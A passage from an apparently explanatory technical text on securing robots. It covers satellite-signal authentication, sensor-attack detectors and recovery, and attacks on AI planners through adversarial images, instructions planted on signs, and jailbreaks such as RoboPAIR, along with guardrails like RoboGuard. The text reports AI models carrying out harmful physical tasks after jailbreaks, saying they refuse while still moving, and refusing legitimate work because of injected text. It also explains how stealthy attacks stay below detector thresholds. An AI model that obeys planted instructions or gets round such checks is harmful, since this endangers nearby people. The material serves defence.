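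Wheel encoders are the hardest of these sensors to falsify from a distance, because they count the turns of a shaft inside the robot. Even without an attack, they can still mislead the robot. If a wheel slips on spilled oil, the encoder counts its turns correctly, but the robot hasn't moved as far as the count implies.

### Authenticating satellite signals

Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, offers civilian users the most advanced signal protection. Each satellite transmits a navigation message, which gives the satellite's orbit and clock data, and a ranging code, whose arrival time gives the distance to the satellite. Galileo authenticates the navigation message with a service called Open Service Navigation Message Authentication (OSNMA), which became operational on 24 July 2025.

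An ordinary message authentication code would not work for a broadcast, because every receiver could forge messages with the shared key. OSNMA avoids this problem by publishing each key late:

1. The satellite broadcasts its navigation message, followed by a 40-bit tag computed with a key that is still secret.
2. In a later 30-second block, the satellite publishes the key.
3. The receiver checks that the key is genuine, recomputes the tag and compares the two.

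The keys form a chain in which each is the hash of the one published after it. The receiver can check a new key by hashing it repeatedly until it reaches a starting key that Galileo has signed, but nobody can work out the next key from the current one. Receivers therefore store no secret keys (Simon, 2026, *OSNMA definition, status and future developments*). An attacker who guesses a tag has about a one in 1.1 trillion (2⁴⁰) chance of being right.

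Once a key is public, anyone can forge tags with it, so the receiver has to reject old messages. It compares the time in the signal with its own clock, usually allowing a difference of up to 30 seconds. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical Spoofing Attacks against Galileo OSNMA with Time-Synchronization Manipulation*, exploited this dependence without breaking the cryptography. They set the receiver's clock back and sent forged signals dated to that earlier time, for which the keys were already public. Two commercial receivers and two software receivers accepted the signals as authentic and reported positions that the researchers had chosen. The attack works only if the attacker can change the receiver's clock, for example because the clock takes its time from an unauthenticated internet server, so a robot maker can prevent it by protecting the time source.

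OSNMA has a second gap because it authenticates the message but not its arrival time, and a better clock doesn't fix this. Radio waves travel about 300 m in a microsecond, so an attacker who sends a genuine message with altered timing can keep the tag valid while changing the calculated distance by hundreds of metres.

Galileo's Signal Authentication Service (SAS) is meant to close this gap by encrypting the ranging code of another Galileo signal. *GalSAS-SDR-SIM* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works. The receiver downloads short pieces of the encrypted code in advance, each locked with an OSNMA key that the satellite will publish later. At set times, the receiver records a few milliseconds of the satellite's signal. When the satellite publishes the key, the receiver unlocks the corresponding piece and looks for it in the recording. If it finds the piece at the expected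 moment, the distance measurement is genuine.

SAS is not yet in service. The first position fix with real satellites was made on 16 September 2026, when five of them transmitted the encrypted signal for two hours to receivers in Norway and the Netherlands. The service is due to be validated in 2027, according to ESA's *Galileo's first civil authenticated position fix under spoofing conditions*. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo Signal Authentication Service underway* (2025) states the aim of encrypting the signal on all but three Galileo satellites by the end of 2026.

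Even then, the receiver will have to wait for a key before it can check a signal. If that takes 30 seconds, the yard robot can travel 60 m in the meantime. Meaconing also remains possible in principle, because a rebroadcast signal contains the correct encrypted code and differs only in arriving late. The receiver needs an accurate clock to notice the delay.

Jamming can cause satellite signal authentication to fail without any spoofing. RNTF's *Galileo ONSMA impacted by jamming* (2026) reports that researchers from the Finnish Geospatial Research Institute measured this during real interference in eastern Estonia. Their receiver kept tracking the satellites, but authentication failed for some of them. If a robot stops after every failed check, an attacker can easily paralyse it with a jammer. If it instead uses unauthenticated positions, an attacker can jam the authentication and then spoof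 the signal. A better response is to temporarily stop using satellite positions and navigate with other sensors.

Use of OSNMA is growing, partly because of regulation. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Celebrating one year of Galileo OSNMA* (2026) notes that since December 2025 all newly registered trucks and buses in the EU must have a tachograph that supports OSNMA. This protects the record of the journey, but it protects a self-driving truck's steering only if the steering software also uses the authenticated position.

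### Predict, measure, subtract, test

Most sensors have no equivalent of OSNMA, so the robot has to judge whether their measurements are plausible. The estimator already subtracts its prediction from each measurement to get the residual. A detector then tests whether the residual is larger than ordinary errors would produce.

The *chi-squared test* examines one moment at a time. For a single sensor it computes

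g = (r / σ)²

where r is the residual and σ its usual size (its standard deviation). With several sensors, r becomes a list of residuals and the formula becomes g = rᵀΣ⁻¹r, where the matrix Σ describes how large the errors usually are and how they vary together. If the errors follow a normal distribution, g follows a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as there are residuals. The designer can therefore choose a false-alarm rate and read the threshold from a table.

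Suppose σ is 5 cm for the warehouse robot's lidar position. A threshold of 10.83 corresponds to a residual of 16.5 cm and gives a false alarm in 0.1% of updates, or 36 an hour at 10 updates a second. Raising the threshold to 15.14 reduces this to about four an hour, but residuals of up to 19.5 cm then raise no alarm.

The test has no memory. A residual of 16 cm gives g = 10.24, just below the first threshold, and could continue all day without an alarm, although such a residual is very unlikely to occur by chance several times in a row. The *cumulative sum* test, or CUSUM, adds up the evidence:

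S(k+1) = max(0, S(k) + |r(k)| − b)

Here |r(k)| is the size of the residual at step k, and b is an allowance for ordinary errors. The sum S starts at zero and never falls below it, and the detector raises an alarm when S exceeds a threshold τ. If b is 0.06 m, τ is 0.30 m and the residual stays at 0.16 m, S grows by 0.10 m at every step. At the third step S equals the threshold but does not exceed it, so the detector raises the alarm at the fourth step, after 0.4 seconds.

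| Residual held at | Growth of S per step | Alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 0.06 m | 0 m | Never |
| 0.07 m | 0.01 m | Step 31 (3.1 s) |
| 0.16 m | 0.10 m | Step 4 (0.4 s) |
| 0.40 m | 0.34 m | Step 1 (0.1 s) |

### Attacks that stay below the threshold

An attacker who knows b can hold the residual at exactly 0.06 m. This is a *stealthy attack*, which moves the robot's position estimate without triggering the detector. With the filter weight K = 0.4, each update shifts the estimate by 0.4 × 0.06 = 0.024 m, or 24 cm a second. The robot steers to keep its estimated position on the path, so it actually moves off the path in the opposite direction.

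The damage has a limit, which follows from the CUSUM formula. If S never exceeds τ, the residuals over n steps can add up to at most nb + τ. The shift in the estimate is K times their sum, so

shift ≤ K × (nb + τ)

For the warehouse robot, this comes to 2.52 m after 10 seconds, of which only 0.12 m comes from τ. Nagata and colleagues cite an analysis in which an error of 0.29 m was enough to take a car out of its lane on an ordinary road. With these settings, an attacker could cause an error that large in less than a second.

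Lowering b to 0.03 m would halve the rate of drift but cause frequent false alarms. If σ is 0.05 m, the average size of an ordinary residual is about 0.04 m, so S would rise by about 0.01 m per step on a healthy robot and trigger a false alarm roughly every three seconds. b therefore has to be larger than the average size of an ordinary residual, and an attacker can always use the difference. Raising τ makes false alarms rarer without increasing the steady drift, but it delays the detection of larger attacks.

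The attack on Baidu's self-driving software showed that more sensors don't automatically solve the problem. In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) developed a way to prepare this kind of attack offline, so an attacker doesn't need to solve equations while following the car. The preparation took at most half a day and found suitable settings with an average success rate of over 80%.

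Another detector might catch an attack that a CUSUM misses, so it is useful to define stealth without reference to a particular detector. Pajic's Duke University slides, *Securing Autonomy for Contested World*, do this by comparing the probability distributions of sensor readings with and without the attack. The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures the difference between the two distributions and is zero if they are identical. An attack is strictly stealthy if the divergence is always zero, and ε-stealthy if it never exceeds log(1/(1 − ε²)). This limit means that no detector's detection rate can exceed its false-alarm rate by more than ε. If ε is 0.1 and the false-alarm rate is 1%, even the best possible detector catches at most 11% of these attacks.

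Pajic also gives a condition under which an almost perfectly stealthy attack can cause an arbitrarily large deviation. The vehicle must be stable with its controller but unstable without it, as a drone is, so that small differences in its state grow unless the controller corrects them. The attacker starts a tiny deviation, lets it grow and feeds the controller readings consistent with a normal flight. This requires a good model of the drone and control of every sensor that would reveal the deviation. Protecting even one such sensor can stop the attack.

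### From control invariants to current detectors

Akowuah and Kong define a physical invariant as a property that a physical system always has, because its state changes according to physical laws. For instance, the warehouse robot can't slow by more than 0.2 m/s in a tenth of a second, so a lidar position that implies a sudden stop must be wrong.

Choi, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, built a detector called control invariants. They derived equations that predict a vehicle's next state and added a check against those predictions to its control program. Usama (2018), in *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles with Control Invariants*, explains that the program adds up the differences between predicted and observed states within a monitoring window and raises an alarm if the total exceeds a threshold. Choi's team applied the method to eleven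 vehicles, including drones with four and six rotors and a ground rover. It detected attacks on sensors, motor signals and the control program's parameters, and it needed very little computing time.

*Out of Control* (Dash, Karimibiuki and Pattabiraman, 2019) tested stealthy attacks against a detector of this type on a real drone, a real rover and simulators of the ArduPilot autopilot. The detector missed the attacks, and the vehicles crashed or strayed far from their targets. The earlier success with eleven vehicles evidently depended on attackers who didn't adapt to the detector.

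In *SAVIOR*, Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues (2020) then proposed more robust physical invariants, implemented them on two widely used open-source controllers for aerial and ground vehicles, and reported that they were effective. Dash and colleagues' 2019 tests predate SAVIOR, so they don't show whether it would have caught the same attacks. A more accurate model of the vehicle makes stealthy attacks less harmful, because ordinary residuals become smaller and the designer can lower the allowance b. The designer can't lower it to zero, because wind, worn tyres and changing loads always leave some error.

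Detectors from 2025 and 2026 rely more on comparing independent sources. Their developers tested them on different vehicles and attacks, so the results can't be used to rank them.

Nagata and colleagues' defence, ISD-SLAM, compares the movement calculated from the lidar with the movement measured by inertial sensors and wheel encoders. It combines the errors in direction and speed into a weighted sum. In simulation, on routes not used to set the weights, 96% of its alarms were correct and it caught 97% of attacks. The researchers acknowledge that choosing good weights is difficult if the robot's route is unknown in advance. A warehouse with fixed aisles avoids much of this difficulty.

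The comparison works because a laser doesn't affect a wheel encoder, but it would fail if the attacker could falsify both sources consistently. *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots* reports that attackers can defeat satellite-spoofing detectors based on inertial sensors by tracking the vehicle's motion and adjusting the false signal to match. According to Surve and colleagues, researchers usually test sensor defences against one type of attack at a time, not against coordinated attacks on several sensors. Detection rates such as 97% may therefore overstate how well these defences work against a well-equipped attacker.

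Robots that check each other's positions can miss false signals in a similar way. *Rigid-Covert GNSS Spoofing of UAV Swarms* (2026) examines an attack that shifts the satellite-derived positions of all the drones in a swarm by the same amount. If two drones are 20 m apart and both reported positions move 10 m east, those positions still match the measured distance between the drones. To detect the shift, at least some drones need an absolute position source that doesn't depend on satellites, such as a camera that recognises landmarks.

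### Physical watermarking

An attacker can also record genuine sensor readings and play them back later. If the recording shows the warehouse robot driving normally down an aisle, the residuals will be normal as well. *Physical watermarking* makes old recordings recognisable. The controller adds small random disturbances to its commands, stores them and checks whether they reappear in the measurements.

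Suppose the warehouse robot drives 0.05 m/s faster or slower than planned, switching at random every tenth of a second. The lidar measures speed with a typical error of 0.1 m/s, so a single reading doesn't reveal the disturbance. The detector therefore multiplies each measured deviation from the planned speed by +1 if the disturbance was upwards and by −1 if it was downwards, then averages the results. After 100 readings, random errors affect the average by about 0.01 m/s (0.1/√100). The average is near 0.05 m/s for genuine readings, five times that amount, but near zero for a recording, because it contains another day's disturbances.

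The check takes 10 seconds, in which the robot can travel 20 m, and the constant small speed changes use energy and wear out the motors. Larger speed changes would shorten the check but make the ride rougher.

Watermarking also fails against an attacker who adds an error to live readings. If the attacker shifts the lidar position by another 2 cm at every update, the readings still contain the random speed changes and pass the check. A successful check therefore proves that the measurements respond to the robot's current movements, but not that they are accurate. It proves nothing if the attacker can read the random speed changes from the controller and add them to a recording.

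### How many false sensors a robot can tolerate

Some methods estimate the state correctly without an alarm, provided enough sensors are honest. In *Secure Estimation and Control for Cyber-Physical Systems Under Adversarial Attacks*, Fawzi, Tabuada and Diggavi (2014) proved exactly how many that takes, under these conditions:

- The system is linear, and the defender knows the equations that describe its motion and its sensors.
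- The attacker falsifies at most q sensors and always the same ones, but can make them report anything.
- The other sensors have no errors at all.

The defender can then reconstruct the state exactly from a series of measurements if and only if any two possible states would produce different readings in more than 2q sensors. Suppose two positions of the robot differ in the readings of only 2q sensors. When the robot is in the first position, an attacker could make half of these sensors give the readings for the second. When it is in the second, the attacker could make the other half give the readings for the first. The defender would receive the same readings in both cases, so no algorithm could tell the positions apart. The defender therefore cannot tolerate false readings from half or more of the sensors.

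Five sensors that each measure position directly can therefore tolerate two false ones. Taking the middle value, or median, is enough to achieve this. Suppose the warehouse robot is at 10.00 m:

| False sensors | Readings in order (m) | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.98, 9.99, 10.00, 10.02, 10.03 | 10.00 m |
| 2 | 9.98, 10.00, 10.03, 14.00, 14.00 | 10.03 m |
| 3 | 9.98, 10.00, 14.00, 14.00, 14.00 | 14.00 m |

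With two false readings, the median always lies between the lowest and highest honest ones, whatever values the attacker chooses, but with three, the attacker decides the result. Because real sensors have errors, the median is only as accurate as the honest sensors, and an attacker with two false readings can still push it to the lowest or highest honest reading.

The number of sensors on a robot can be misleading. A robot with three position sensors and two wheel encoders has five sensors but tolerates only one false one. The encoders measure movement, so their readings can't distinguish a robot at 10 m from one at 14 m. Only the three position sensors show that difference, and more than two must show it to tolerate one false sensor, or more than four to tolerate two. The theorem gives the number of false sensors a robot can withstand, but not the number an attacker can reach. Five identical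 lidars meet the mathematical condition, but one laser might mislead all of them, which would make q five.

### Recovery after detection

After an alarm, the robot has to find the false sensor. It can leave out each source in turn and check whether the rest agree. Suppose the lidar puts the warehouse robot at 12.0 m, the ceiling markers at 10.0 m and the radio beacons at 10.1 m. Leaving out the lidar reduces the disagreement to 10 cm, while leaving out either of the others still leaves a difference of about 2 m, so the lidar is probably false. With only two sources, the robot can tell from a disagreement that one of them is wrong but not which one.

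Alarms may also be wrong. *Active Bayesian Inference for Robust Control under Sensor False Data Injection Attacks* (2026) describes LASE-AD, a system that uses alarms as evidence to estimate the probability that each sensor is under attack, and gathers more information before deciding which sensors to trust. It performed much better than existing estimation methods, especially when attacks were long or affected several sensors. However, the only test was on a simulated cart that balances a pole, which is far simpler than a mobile robot.

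Excluding the false sensor doesn't repair the estimate it has already corrupted. In the example with a residual of 16 cm, the alarm comes after four updates, and by then the estimate is wrong by 4 × 0.4 × 16 cm, or about 26 cm. The robot should therefore go back to an estimate saved before S began to rise and recalculate its position from the stored wheel movements. A stealthy attack makes this difficult, because nobody knows when it began.

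If no other position source is available, the robot can continue by dead reckoning, which means adding up its own movements from the last trusted position, but the errors add up too. If its direction is wrong by 1°, the robot is 35 cm off to the side after 20 m. In an aisle with 50 cm to spare on each side, it would hit a rack after about 29 m, or 14 seconds at full speed. It should stop or reach a safe place well before then. With a constant direction error, driving more slowly gives the robot more time but no more distance. If the error grows with time, as it does with many gyroscopes, driving slowly shortens the safe distance.

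When ISD-SLAM detects an attack, it discards the lidar position and navigates by dead reckoning with the inertial sensors. After the attack, it restarts the lidar software and joins the new track to the old one. In simulation, this prevented the large position errors that occurred without the defence. To join the tracks, the system assumes that the vehicle kept a constant speed between the alarm and the restart, which may be a poor assumption for a warehouse robot that brakes and turns at every junction.

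Aircraft can't simply stop when their sensors are attacked, so they need another way to estimate their motion. In *Software-based Realtime Recovery from Sensor Attacks on Robotic Vehicles*, Choi, Kate and colleagues (2020) replaced the readings of attacked sensors with values calculated from a model of the vehicle. In tests on six vehicle systems, including a real quadrotor and a rover, this prevented crashes even when the attack affected several sensors. Pajic describes MARS, a system for drones whose inertial sensors are under acoustic attack. It estimates the drone's motion from rotor speeds, satellite positioning and a compass, and in separate stages it returns the drone to a near-hover, brakes it and lets it fly on. This estimate is less precise than normal inertial measurement, but the acoustic attack doesn't affect it. It is no longer reliable if the attacker also spoofs the satellite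 signal.

Good absolute references allow a much more complete recovery. In the swarm study, a few drones with anchors reduced the position error of the others from about 10.1 m to 0.39 m. In a simulation with camera images, the median error after recovery was 7.1 cm, although the false position had drifted by 3.2 m. Anchors can also drift slowly. The study's method distinguishes this from an attack by looking for a sudden change, so an attacker who imitates slow drift would be harder to detect.

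The robot also has to decide when to trust the sensor again. In one MARS experiment, a half-second attack recurred every two seconds, and the drone detected it and recovered each time. Repeated attacks are more dangerous for a robot that relies on dead reckoning. If the warehouse robot starts using the lidar again as soon as its residual looks normal, each new burst can add a few centimetres of position error before the robot detects it. The robot would be safer ignoring the lidar until it has confirmed its position independently, for instance by driving over a floor marker.

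## Sound decisions: protecting AI planners from manipulated scenes and instructions

Even if the warehouse robot knows its position, runs approved software and receives accurate sensor data, its AI planner can still send it into an aisle where a worker is kneeling. An attacker can cause this through three inputs:

- *Altered scene*: a printed pattern in the aisle makes the model overlook the worker.
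- *Instruction in the scene*: the model reads a sign and obeys it as if the operator had written it.
- *Harmful request*: a user who may assign tasks asks for something dangerous, usually in disguise.

Signatures don't stop these attacks, because the images and messages are genuine. Unlike a backdoor, the attacks also work on a model that nobody has tampered with.

### Written plans and motor commands

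A language model used as a planner writes steps for other software to carry out. For the warehouse robot, a plan might be:

goto(aisle_6), goto(aisle_7), goto(station_2)

Each step in the plan specifies a function and a place, so a second program can check the plan against a rule such as "stay out of aisle 7" before the robot moves.

A vision-language-action model outputs movement commands instead of such a plan. OpenVLA, for example, computes seven numbers that move a robot arm slightly, then takes a new image and computes the next seven. These numbers can't be checked directly against a rule about places or people. Moving two centimetres forward is harmless in empty space but not if someone's hand is there, and a collision may result from 50 commands that each look harmless. A checker would have to predict where the commands lead and know what is there before the next command is due.

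Feng and colleagues point out that text filters applied to a robot's written plan don't verify whether an action respects the limits of the robot's joints, hardware and surroundings. They recommend checking the plan's physical feasibility as well as its meaning.

### Where untrusted data reaches the planner

Nagaraja and colleagues model a ground robot connected to a local server, which uses a language model in the cloud. They identify six places where data crosses into or out of a protected part of the system:

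| Crossing | What an attacker could send through it in the warehouse |
|---|---|
| User and server | A task with a harmful addition |
| Server and cloud model | A plan with an unsafe speed |
| Fixed camera to server | A sign held up to the ceiling camera |
| Outside services | A false notice that obstacle avoidance is suspended |
| Server and robot | Altered commands or sensor data |
| Robot and surroundings | A misleading object in the aisle |

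The server combines the task, a description of the scene, stored context and the safety rules into one text for the language model. Words on a sign can compete with the operator's order because the model receives both in that text. The server checks the form of the model's plan, then sends the commands to the robot. Nothing between the user and the motors independently checks whether the plan is safe, so safety depends on the language model refusing to produce an unsafe plan, which the attacker's text is meant to prevent.

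Outside services are especially hard to monitor. If the cloud model queries a compromised service, the server receives the resulting plan but not the false notice that led to it. A malicious instruction can also outlast the attack if the server stores it and includes it in later requests. Nagaraja and colleagues worked out these attack paths in theory and have not tested them on a robot, although published attacks support each one.

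### Small changes to an image

In *FreezeVLA*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2025) searched for image changes that make a vision-language-action model stop and ignore its instructions. They changed each colour value by at most 4 of 255 levels, which a person would hardly notice. In simulated tasks, the attack worked on 95.4% of images with OpenVLA, 73.3% with SpatialVLA and 59.8% with π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. Random noise of the same size never stopped SpatialVLA or π0 and stopped OpenVLA in only 8.3% of cases, so sensitivity to poor images does not explain the attack's success.

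The attacker needed full access to the model but did not need to know the user's instruction. All three models are open, so full access is a realistic assumption for a robot that uses one of them unchanged. However, the researchers altered the images digitally. If the robot's camera signs its images, an attacker would have to achieve the same effect with a physical object, despite changes in light, distance and angle. The success rates are therefore weak evidence of how often a sticker in an aisle would work.

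A frozen robot is usually less dangerous than one that drives into people, but Wang and colleagues warn that people may be slow to intervene because it can look as if it is on standby or has finished its task. Staying still also helps the attack persist, because the robot's camera keeps the same view.

*Adversarial training* prepares a model for such changes. For each training image, the developer searches for the small change that causes the largest error, then trains the model to choose the correct action anyway:

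minimise over the weights: average of [ maximum over small changes δ of error(image + δ) ]

The inner search slows training. If it takes 10 steps and each takes about as long as an ordinary training step, training takes about 11 times as long. The model also tends to lose some accuracy on unaltered images. The developer has to decide in advance which changes count as small, so a model trained on faint noise may still fail on an image with a bright sticker.

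### Certified robustness

Adversarial training gives no guarantee, because a better search might find a change that the developer's search missed. *Certified robustness* is a mathematical proof that no change up to a stated size can alter the model's answer for a particular image.

One common method is randomised smoothing. Suppose the planner has to decide whether aisle 7 is clear:

1. The software makes many copies of the camera image and adds different random noise to each.
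2. The model classifies every copy as "clear" or "blocked".
3. The software takes the majority answer and calculates a lower limit p for the probability that the model gives this answer on a noisy copy.
4. If p is above one half, the answer is certified up to the size R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p).

Here σ is the strength of the noise, and Φ⁻¹ converts the probability p into a number of standard deviations. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all colour values, which range from 0 to 1. With σ = 0.25 and p = 0.99, R is 0.25 × 2.33, or about 0.58.

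The certificate covers only small disturbances. A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Changing each by 4 of 255 levels, the maximum in *FreezeVLA*, gives a disturbance with a total size of about 6.1, ten times the certified limit. A sticker that covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes their values by half the scale has a size of about 43, roughly 75 times the limit. Stronger noise would raise the certified limit but also make the worker harder for the model to recognise.

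The method also takes time. Showing with 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.99 requires about 690 noisy copies that all give the same answer. At 50 ms each, processing them one after another would take more than 34 seconds. A powerful processor can handle many at once, but the robot's other software needs that processor too.

A certified answer can still be wrong. If the model wrongly classifies aisle 7 as clear, the certificate proves only that small changes to the image won't alter that classification.

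### Text that the robot reads as an order

*When Prompts Control Robots* (2026) distinguishes two ways to inject instructions. An attacker can add text to the task, for instance through a compromised task queue, or put it on a notice or label in the camera's view. *The Shawshank Redemption of Embodied AI* (2025) considers attackers who can't send the robot prompts and can act only through its surroundings. In the warehouse, such an attacker could be a visitor with a sheet of paper.

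It is uncertain how often this would work on a real robot. In *When Prompts Control Robots*, the researchers passed the text directly to the language model instead of having a camera read it, and they describe their success rates as an upper bound. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents*, a 2026 survey, lists PINA, a navigation attack from the same year, as tested only in simulation. It lists RIPA, another 2026 attack, which delivers instructions through images, speech and lidar data, as tested on an experimental ROS 2 system.

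One defence is to separate instructions from observations. The server labels the operator's task as an instruction and everything the camera captures as an observation, which the planner may use as information but must not obey. Labels alone don't guarantee this separation, because the language model processes both as text and may still follow a command that appears in an observation.

The robot can't simply ignore all writing, either. *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) describes two cases with a real robot arm. In one, a user told the arm to box a toy rabbit, but a handwritten note warned that its paint was still wet. The unprotected GPT-4o model ignored the note and moved the toy. In the other, a nearby artwork contained the words "stop look around", and the same model refused a legitimate task. The researchers' defence checked whether each text was relevant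 to the task and handled both cases correctly. These two cases illustrate the idea but are too few to establish an error rate.

A stricter rule would let text in the scene add restrictions but never remove them. A "wet floor" sign could then slow the warehouse robot, while a "safety rules suspended" sign would have no effect. Software outside the language model would have to enforce this, for example by keeping the speed limit where the planner can't change it. Anyone could still halt the robot with a false warning, so the rule protects people but not the robot's availability.

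### Harmful requests

A *jailbreak* is a prompt that gets around a language model's training to refuse harmful requests. In *Jailbreaking LLM-Controlled Robots*, Robey, Ravichandran and colleagues (2024) presented RoboPAIR, a program that searches for such prompts automatically. They tested seven harmful tasks on each of three systems, with five attempts per task.

| System | Attacker's access | Plain request succeeded | RoboPAIR succeeded |
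|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins, Nvidia's driving model | Everything, including the weights | 5 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Clearpath Jackal, a wheeled robot with GPT-4o | Language model and system design, but not the control software | 1 of 35 | 35 of 35 |
| Unitree Go2 with GPT-3.5 | Voice commands | 3 of 35 | 35 of 35 |

All 35 attempts succeeded, which would imply a true success rate of at least 92%, with 95% confidence, if the attempts were independent. They were not fully independent, since each task was repeated five times. Dolphins only described dangerous driving in response to recorded video, whereas the Go2 physically carried out the actions. Before attacking the Go2, the researchers extracted the hidden instructions that its maker gives the language model.

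The Go2's language model could switch off the robot's obstacle avoidance because the maker had included that function among the model's commands. The warehouse robot's planner should not have such a command.

In *BadRobot*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) used only voice commands against two robot arms controlled by GPT-4 Turbo. They tried each attack 35 times. On average, the arms carried out 69% of the harmful requests, compared with 23% when the researchers made the requests without an attack. In some tests, the model refused in words but still issued the movement command. A filter that reads only the model's reply would miss this, so a check has to examine the movement commands.

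Zhang and colleagues tried two defences on another model, LLaVA. The first compared the model's words with its actions. This reduced the success rate of the attack that exploits mismatches between them from 36% to 21%, but had little effect on the other attacks. The second trained the model further on simulated physical experience. This reduced the success rate of disguised requests from 60% to 49%, but made the model slightly more vulnerable to the other two attacks. *Robotics-Inspired Guardrails for Foundation Models in Socially Sensitive Domains* (2026) argues that training improves average behaviour but does not protect against adversarial prompts. The low success rate of plain requests and the high success rate of jailbreaks are consistent with this.

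These experiments used models from 2024 or earlier, so newer models may refuse more often. But whether a command is harmful also depends on the surroundings. As Robey and colleagues note, walking forward is dangerous only if someone is in the way, and a model can't judge that from the request alone.

### How RoboGuard checks a plan

*Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, which places a checker between the planner and the robot. The designer first writes safety rules in ordinary language and lists the robot's functions. In the main experiments, the rules were to respect privacy, harm nobody and avoid hazardous areas.

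While the robot works, RoboGuard turns these rules into limits for the current scene. A second language model works through the rules one by one, using the robot's map to work out what each rule forbids. The map is a network of regions and objects that shows which regions connect and where each object is. If it shows a worker in aisle 7, "harm nobody" becomes "do not go to aisle 7".

This second model doesn't receive the user's request, so a jailbreak in that request can't reach it directly. The researchers call the model a root of trust, but the term overstates how far it can be trusted, because a large language model is far too complex for engineers to examine closely.

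The second model writes its conclusions in linear temporal logic, a notation for statements about the order of events. Two rules for the warehouse could be:

- G(!goto(aisle_7)): at all times (G), do not (!) go to aisle 7.
- G(goto(exit_1) → F(!goto(exit_1))): whenever the robot goes to the emergency exit, it must eventually (F) go elsewhere and not block it.

RoboGuard joins all the rules with "and" (∧) into one specification:

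φ_safe = φ₁ ∧ φ₂ ∧ … ∧ φₙ

An ordinary program then converts the specification into an automaton, a set of states with fixed transitions between them. For the first rule, two states, "allowed" and "violated", are enough. The program reads the plan step by step. After goto(aisle_6), the automaton is still in "allowed". After goto(aisle_7), it moves to "violated" and stays there, even though the last step, goto(station_2), is harmless. The plan fails because the automaton ends in "violated".

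Ravichandran and colleagues describe the next stage as following the original plan as far as the rules permit, but their simpler published algorithm returns the plan unchanged if it passes and returns the safety specification if it fails. It doesn't remove the forbidden step or find a detour, so the warehouse robot would reach station 2 only if its planner proposed another route.

The researchers prove that this output always satisfies φ_safe, whatever plan the language model proposes. The proof requires each step of the plan to correspond to exactly one statement in the logic, a condition which the raw motor commands of a vision-language-action model don't meet. The proof also doesn't show that φ_safe contains the right rules.

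### What RoboGuard achieved

The simulated tests used a GPT-4o planner, seven harmful tasks in ten wordings each, and three kinds of environment, or 210 trials per attack.

| Attack | Unsafe plans without RoboGuard | Unsafe plans with RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Plain request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| RoboPAIR, prepared without RoboGuard | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker sees RoboGuard's decisions | Not applicable | 2.5% |
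| RoboPAIR, attacker also sees the map | Not applicable | 2.9% |
| RoboPAIR, attacker also sees the rules and reasoning | Not applicable | 3.8% |
| RoboPAIR, full access | Not applicable | 5.2% |

The last four rows are the most informative, because the attacker adapted to the defence. But the attacking program had only five rounds to improve each prompt, so an attacker with more rounds might achieve a success rate above 5.2%.

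In tests on a real Jackal robot under RoboPAIR attack, the same planner carried out all 35 harmful tasks without RoboGuard and none with it. Zero out of 35 is still compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 8%. The robot completed all ten safe tasks with RoboGuard running.

Failures occurred when the second language model wrote inadequate rules. In some scenes, for instance, it had to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon as well as a tool. In the simulated office building, removing the model's step-by-step reasoning raised the success rate of attacks from 4.3% to 12.8%, and to 25.7% when the researchers also made its output more random.

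### Comparisons and later checkers

*Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) compares RoboGuard with several other checkers under five jailbreak attacks. All the checkers substantially reduced the number of attacks that led to a hazard, which supports the main claim for RoboGuard, but none was best on every measure. AgentSpec interfered least with safe tasks. Agents completed 63.8% of these tasks with it and 64.8% without any checker. RoboGuard's perfect score on only ten safe tasks is therefore probably too little evidence that it never interferes with such tasks.

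In the benchmark, safe tasks also took 2.77 times as long with RoboGuard. If that ratio applied to the warehouse robot's planner, a new plan would take 2.77 seconds instead of one, and the robot would travel about 5.5 m while following the old plan.

*RoboSafe* (2025) presents a later checker that bases its reasoning on the robot's observations and past actions rather than on the user's prompt. It reports strong protection against jailbreaks and a negligible increase in running time. In the benchmark, however, tasks took 4.45 times as long with RoboSafe, the slowest result recorded. The two studies measured time differently, so a robot maker should repeat the measurement with its own planner and tasks.

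Safety rules also miss some harmful plans. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) addresses "safety-compliant mission hijacking", in which an attacker redirects the robot without breaking a safety rule. For example, a false instruction could make the warehouse robot deliver goods to a thief at the wrong loading dock, even while it drives slowly and avoids every worker. RoboGuard's three rules would allow this. To prevent it, a checker would also have to compare the destination with the order that the operator authorised.

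### A checker that relies on the deceived camera

Suppose an attacker hangs a printed pattern in aisle 7 that makes the robot's vision software overlook the kneeling worker. The planner proposes a route through the aisle. RoboGuard's second language model checks the map for people, but the map comes from the same camera and shows nobody there, so the model writes no rule against entering aisle 7. The automaton accepts the plan. Because the plan satisfies every rule in φ_safe, the proof still holds, but the worker is in danger.

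Ravichandran and colleagues acknowledge that RoboGuard needs an accurate map and that a badly corrupted one would cause safety failures. In one of their real-world tests, the map started empty, so RoboGuard let the robot explore and added a rule against approaching a person only after the robot had found one. This is sensible when the camera works, but if the camera misses a person, RoboGuard treats that person as absent. The adaptive attackers could see the map in some tests but did not falsify it, so the 5.2% figure does not measure how well RoboGuard resists a falsified map.

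A better language model in the checker would not help, since it would reason correctly from the same false map. The checker needs a source of information that the pattern doesn't affect, such as a lidar mounted in the aisle. The designer can also reverse the rule, so that the robot needs evidence that the aisle is empty:

G(goto(aisle_7) → clear(aisle_7))

The robot may now enter aisle 7 only if the separate lidar has recently reported it clear. The lidar detects the worker's body regardless of the pattern, so the attacker would have to fool both sensors at once. If the lidar fails or its report is too old, the robot may not enter.

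The map can also carry instructions to the checker. RoboGuard doesn't show its second language model the user's request, but does give it the names of regions and objects. If the vision software copied the wording of signs into those names, an attacker's text could reach the checker as well as the planner. The map should therefore use labels from a fixed list, such as "sign" or "person", and leave out the words on signs.

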